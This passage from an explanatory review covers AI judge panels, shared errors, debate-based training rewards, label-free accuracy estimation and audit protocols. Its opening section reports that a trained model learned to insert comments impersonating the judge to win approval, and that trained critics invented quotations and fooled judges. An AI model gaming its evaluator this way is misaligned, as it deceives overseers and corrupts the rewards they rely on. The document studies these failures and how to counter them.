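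In the baseline, the judge saw only the model's solution and voted eight times, and the reward was the share of votes that approved it. As training went on, the votes increasingly agreed that the solutions were correct, even as the solutions became less accurate. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Taking eight votes did not prevent this, because they all came from the same judge and shared its weaknesses.

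In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge then largely kept its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers trained it directly on correct answers. It also stayed near its peak, whereas the baseline's accuracy declined. Kenton and colleagues rightly treat this stability as more important than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

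Even when prompted to confirm correct solutions, the critic learned to attack nearly all of them, sometimes by quibbling over the wording of a problem. Because it objects to right and wrong answers alike, an objection is almost worthless as evidence by itself. Only its content can help, and only if the judge examines it. Elasky and colleagues found the same condition for judges without training, but here the critic was under much greater pressure to mislead.

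The debate also needed restrictions to stay useful. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing at great length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without such measures, training by debate would probably teach models to exploit the judge. They report that a similar experiment by Wells and others in 2026 produced critics that fooled the judge, even though the answers became more accurate.

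A rebuttal from the solution's author helped only when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge was easy to fool, and the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the author reply made this judge more reliable and the trained model more accurate. With the normal judge, a rebuttal brought no advantage, which is consistent with the finding that a single critique is usually enough.

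These results support using debate to produce rewards during training on problems with definite answers, but they don't show that a debate makes a particular verdict strong evidence. The training benefit came largely from making wrong solutions harder to pass off as right, so it depended on a critic that trained alongside the model. With critics that did not learn, debate did no better than the baseline.

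## Whether better procedures can recover lost information

When judges share errors or copy one another, statistical methods can try to correct the result using only the verdicts already given. In Kohli's tests, reweighting the votes recovered little of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Adding a step to the procedure, for example running a test or looking up a reference, can help more because it can add evidence that the verdicts didn't contain.

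### Measuring accuracy without an answer key

If three judges make their mistakes independently, their agreement rates reveal how accurate each one is, even if nobody knows the right answers. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, use this to weigh noisy sources of training labels. Let p be the probability that a judge is right, and let a = 2p − 1, so that a is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect judge. If judges 1 and 2 are conditionally independent, and each is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, then

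2 × (their agreement rate) − 1 = a₁a₂

Three judges give three such equations, which we can solve for a₁:

a₁ = √(a₁a₂ × a₁a₃ / a₂a₃)

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so a₁ is √(0.48 × 0.32/0.24) = 0.8, and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. Two judges are not enough, because an agreement rate of 74% also fits one perfect judge and another that is right 74% of the time. Even with three, we have to assume the judges are better than chance, since judges that were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would produce the same three agreement rates.

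The method fails badly when the judges share errors. In the earlier example of easy and hard cases, each judge is right 70% of the time, but any two agree on 82% of cases, so the formula gives an accuracy of 90% for all three. If half the answers are correct, the pattern of verdicts is exactly what three independent judges with 90% accuracy would produce, so no analysis of the verdicts could detect the mistake, even with more judges of the same kind.

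Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove a general version of this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026). If errors can depend on one another in any way, the verdicts are compatible with any share of correct answers from 0% to 100%. The range is no narrower if we assume that correct answers get at least as many approvals as wrong ones. Disagreement is more informative, as Corrada-Emmanuel points out in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025). If two judges disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions, they made at least 30 mistakes between them, so they can't both be more than 85% accurate. If they agree on all 100, they could both be right every time or wrong every time.

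Outside information narrows the range. Suppose a panel approves 70% of answers, and a separate check against known answers shows that it approves at least 90% of correct answers and rejects at least 80% of wrong ones. By Chen and colleagues' formula, between 62.5% and 77.8% of the answers are correct, no matter how the judges' errors depend on one another. Recording which model gave which verdict also narrows the range. In their example of three models labelling toxic text, it made the range about half as wide as counting votes alone did.

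### Ranges and random audits

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) uses a more general three-judge method to estimate how often an AI agent succeeds at its tasks. The method allows a judge to be better at recognising successes than failures. The seven unknowns are the agent's success rate and each judge's accuracy on successes and on failures. Three yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, so there are seven independent numbers from which to solve for the seven unknowns.

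This November 2026 paper replaces the single estimate with a range when the judges may not be independent. The designer sets a limit on how far dependence could have shifted the judges' agreement statistics. The range contains every success rate consistent with the observed statistics and that limit. In a simulated example, the true success rate was 52.5%, and assuming independence gave an estimate of 50.2%. A limit that allowed for the full dependence in the simulation gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%, and half that limit gave 45.7% to 54.7%. Both ranges contain the true rate, but neither shows whether the agent succeeds more than half the time.

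A designer can't determine the right limit from the verdicts alone. Ameur and colleagues set it correctly in the example because they had created the dependence themselves. In practice, the designer would need human labels or other outside evidence, and might do better to use those labels directly. Suppose judges approve 700 of 1,000 answers, and people check 100 answers chosen at random. If the judges approved 70 of these and the people approved 63, the estimated share of correct answers falls from 70% to 63%. This correction is unbiased even if the judges share errors, provided that the human labels are right.

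In the paper's simulations, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges became more dependent. With a random human audit of 10% of cases, the error stayed between 0.6 and 1.0 points. The audit has to cover the work the designer wants to assess, because a judge's accuracy can change with the material. Ameur and colleagues cite figures for web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest task records but only 18% to 48% among the longest.

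An audit like this corrects the estimate of how many answers are right, but it doesn't show which unchecked answers are wrong. Still, human labels are often better value than more AI verdicts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from one model carried only as much information as one to two independent ratings. It recommends buying more human labels when the aim is to estimate an overall rate and the judge is poor at telling the two classes apart.

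A better model of the dependence can sometimes improve verdicts on individual answers too. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* gives an extreme example in which every judge approves half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so a single verdict carries no information. But the judges mostly vote together on correct answers, in one direction or the other, and split on wrong ones. Near-unanimity is therefore strong evidence that an answer is correct, even when nearly all the judges reject it. The paper's method beat the usual ways of combining votes on three real datasets. A designer still needs some reason, beyond the votes themselves, to believe that votes cluster on correct answers and not on wrong ones.

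### Robust averages

Some judges fail because of a technical fault. For example, a program that can't read a judge's output may record a score of 0. If two other judges score the answer 4 out of 5, the average of the three scores is 2.7, but the median is 4.

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) extends this idea to judges who score several qualities at once, such as accuracy and clarity. It uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' sets of scores. This method can catch a judge whose scores are each plausible but form an odd combination. On a panel of three small models with 30% of scores replaced by random extremes, the typical error was 1.18 points with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. When no scores were corrupted, the geometric median increased the error by at most 6.4%.

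The paper also reports that the small panel beat a single model with 18 times as many parameters. But the large model's scores had been corrupted at the same 30% rate, and there were no other models' scores to offset the corrupted ones. The natural rate of unreadable outputs averaged only 0.6% on one benchmark and 3.4% on another. In the most extreme comparisons, where the average did hundreds of times worse, many of the false scores were far outside the scoring scale, so a simple range check would have caught them.

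A robust average protects against a faulty minority but can make things worse when most judges share an error. If the right score is 4 and the judges give 1, 1 and 4, the ordinary average is 2, while the median, a robust average, is 1 because it ignores the only correct score. Acharya and colleagues rule out such shared bias by assuming that the working judges' scores are centred on the truth. For yes-or-no verdicts, the median is the same as the majority vote, so it offers no improvement.

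### Checking the close votes

An outside check can correct errors that the judges share, but a designer has to decide where to use it. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models judge 3,241 computer programs without running them. A program counted as correct if it passed its full test suite. Shu then replaced one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running about a fifth of the checks in that suite.

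Replacing one of the seven votes changed no verdicts when at least five judges agreed, because one vote can't overturn a 5–2 majority. On the 16.2% of programs with a 4–3 vote, it raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points, from 62.1% to 73.3%. Gains on close votes ranged from 10.4 to 23.3 points across the three main set-ups. The effective number of votes fell only slightly, from 2.61 to 2.57, so a designer who looked only at that number would have missed the benefit.

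A designer can therefore skip the test when the vote isn't close and get the same verdicts. Accuracy also depends on whose ballot the test replaces. If it always replaces one from the majority side, the test decides every 4–3 vote, and overall accuracy rises from 82.4% to 85.6%. Replacing a ballot at random raises it to 84.3%.

But the test alone was right 87.6% of the time and the best single judge 87.2%, so the panel was the weakest part of the system. The test also took only 0.05 seconds, compared with 5.7 seconds for a judge's verdict, so there was little reason to save it for close votes. Doing so makes more sense when the check is expensive, such as a review by a specialist. Because the test was part of the full suite, it could never reject a program that counted as correct, whereas a specialist might.

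Close, 4–3 votes were the best place to look for errors, since the panel was wrong on 38% of them and 14% of the rest. But 370 of its 569 errors were on other votes, so even a perfect check of every 4–3 vote would have raised accuracy to only 88.6%.

### Checking the approvals

The remaining errors include those on which every judge agrees. A measure of disagreement can't find them, because it gives a unanimous panel the same value whether the panel is right or wrong (*Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, 2026). In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) therefore check the claims that a panel accepts, including those it accepts unanimously.

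Three small models judged short factual claims from memory. Half the claims were true and half had been altered to contain a wrong number or name. A majority of the panel accepted 58.1% of the true claims and 42.7% of those with a wrong number, so majority approval multiplied the odds that a claim was true by only 1.4. Unanimous approval raised the odds by the same factor, since all three models accepted 27.3% of the true claims and 20.1% of those with a wrong number. For wrong names, majority approval multiplied the odds by 5.4 and unanimous approval by 11.

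*JuryProbe* first uses labelled claims to test whether the three judges on a panel make mistakes on the same claims. It measures how strongly their false approvals correlate and how much more often all three approve a false claim than independent judges would. They did so 3.1 times as often for wrong numbers and 18 times as often for wrong names. If the panel fails the test, the same judges re-examine every claim they accepted, this time with a trusted reference.

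| What happens after the first vote | Wrong numbers accepted | Wrong names accepted | True claims accepted (number set / name set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 42.7% | 11.9% | 58.1% / 63.9% |
| Check only when judges disagree | 20.1% | 3.5% | 76.2% / 84.1% |
| Check every accepted claim | 0% | 0% | 58.1% / 63.9% |
| Check every claim | 0% | 0% | 100% / 100% |

Checking the accepted claims removed all the false approvals but did not recover the true claims that the panel had rejected. The perfect scores depend on references that directly contradicted the altered claims. When a basic search tool supplied the evidence for scientific claims, false approvals fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 59.5% to about 30%.

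The reference check produced all of this improvement. The risk test only determines whether the check is used, and whenever the test flagged a panel, the policy was the same as checking every accepted claim. In a control set where the test found no risk, skipping the checks avoided reference lookups for 28% of claims and raised false approvals by only 0.4 percentage points. But Zhou and Lin built that set themselves, and the test never reliably cleared a panel on naturally written claims. A panel's clearance can also stop being valid when the type of false claim changes. When the researchers replaced the false claims in the control set with claims containing wrong numbers, a panel that had passed the earlier test accepted 42.9% of the new false claims.

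A designer with a limited budget for checks could check all the close votes and a random sample of unanimous approvals. The sample would show how often unanimous approvals are wrong and whether it is worth checking them all.

### Whether another judge would help

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, build a panel one judge at a time. Using a set of labelled cases, they calculate how well the current panel's verdicts predict the labels, measured by the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. They add the judge that reduces this error most, and stop when no remaining judge reduces it by more than a set amount, such as 0.005.

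The method doesn't assume that the judges are independent. In the example of easy and hard cases, the error is 0.210 with one judge, 0.201 with two, 0.194 with three and 0.191 with four. The fourth judge reduces the error by only about 0.002, so the method stops at three judges. If the judges were independent and equally accurate, the fourth would reduce the error by 0.019 and be worth adding.

Zhu and colleagues' policy selects judges by what they add to the current panel. A "copy" adds nothing, whatever company made it. A "complement" helps in general, and a "specialist" helps only on certain kinds of cases, so the policy uses it only for those. On LLMBar, the policy was right 73.3% of the time with an average of 3.5 judges per case, compared with 66.9% for a panel of all seven. When the researchers added four exact copies of one judge, the policy left them out. A method that weighted judges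 by estimated reliability got worse because it gave the duplicated votes too much weight.

On RewardBench and a set of mathematics problems, a trained combination of all the judges had clearly lower error than the selective policy with its smaller panels. The choice of specialists was also unstable, and even the most common ones appeared in only five or six of ten random divisions of the data. Because the method considers one judge at a time, it can also miss judges that are useful only together, like the agents in the earlier coin example that had to combine all three tosses to answer.

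### A protocol for one case

Suppose five AI judges check a sentence in a summary of a supply contract: "Either side may end the contract with 30 days' notice." Clause 12 sets the notice period at 30 days, but an amendment on page 48 changes it to 60.

1. Each judge reads the contract alone, gives a verdict and quotes the passages that support or count against it. Four judges quote clause 12 and approve. The fifth quotes the amendment and rejects. The system stores the private tally of 4–1.
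2. The system confirms that the quoted passages appear in the contract. It then shows all of them to every judge, without names, verdicts or vote counts.
3. The judges vote again, still without seeing one another's votes. Three of the four who approved now reject, so the revised tally is 1–4. The system stores the new verdicts and reasons next to the old ones.
4. A log records which model gave each verdict, when it did so and what it had seen. Here, the first verdicts rest on the contract alone, and the second on the contract, the judge's own first verdict and the quoted passages.
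5. Because the tallies point in opposite directions, a person reads page 48 and settles the question.

An observer should treat the two tallies as a single pattern, rather than adding them together and concluding that the judges are split 5–5. The three changes of mind aren't three separate discoveries either, since they all followed from one judge finding the amendment. The observer can then look at how often the pattern occurred in earlier cases with known answers. Suppose a 4–1 vote that became 1–4 had occurred for 1% of correct sentences and 8% of wrong ones. Seeing that pattern would divide the odds that the sentence is correct by 8, so an observer who started at even odds would put the probability at 11%. One who saw only the private tally, and assumed five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time, would have put it at 93%.

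Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, and private voting has the most evidence behind it. Disclosure helped greatly on HiddenBench, where the agents held different clues, but these judges all have the same contract. Quoted passages can also mislead judges, as plausible but wrong arguments do. Forcing judges to agree lowered accuracy in panels of identical models, and ending with a private vote avoids this. Hiding the vote counts should protect a lone dissenter, because unanimous opposition causes more harmful revisions than mixed opposition.

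The case for keeping both tallies and a log comes mainly from the models of cascades and repeated voting. None of these studies tested the full sequence, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. A developer could measure how much the passages help by having some judges vote a second time without the passages.

The second round adds the most computation. By *PACE*'s formula, two rounds of full discussion among five judges can use as many tokens as 20 private answers, although sharing only short quotations would use fewer. If the judges disagreed in 30% of cases, and the system ran the second round for those and a random 5% of the unanimous ones, the average case would use about as many tokens as ten private answers. Storing the tallies and the log costs almost nothing. Outside evidence may well cost more than the judges. In *JuryProbe*, the judges' calls cost about a thousandth of a cent per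 claim, and the main expense was finding a trustworthy reference.
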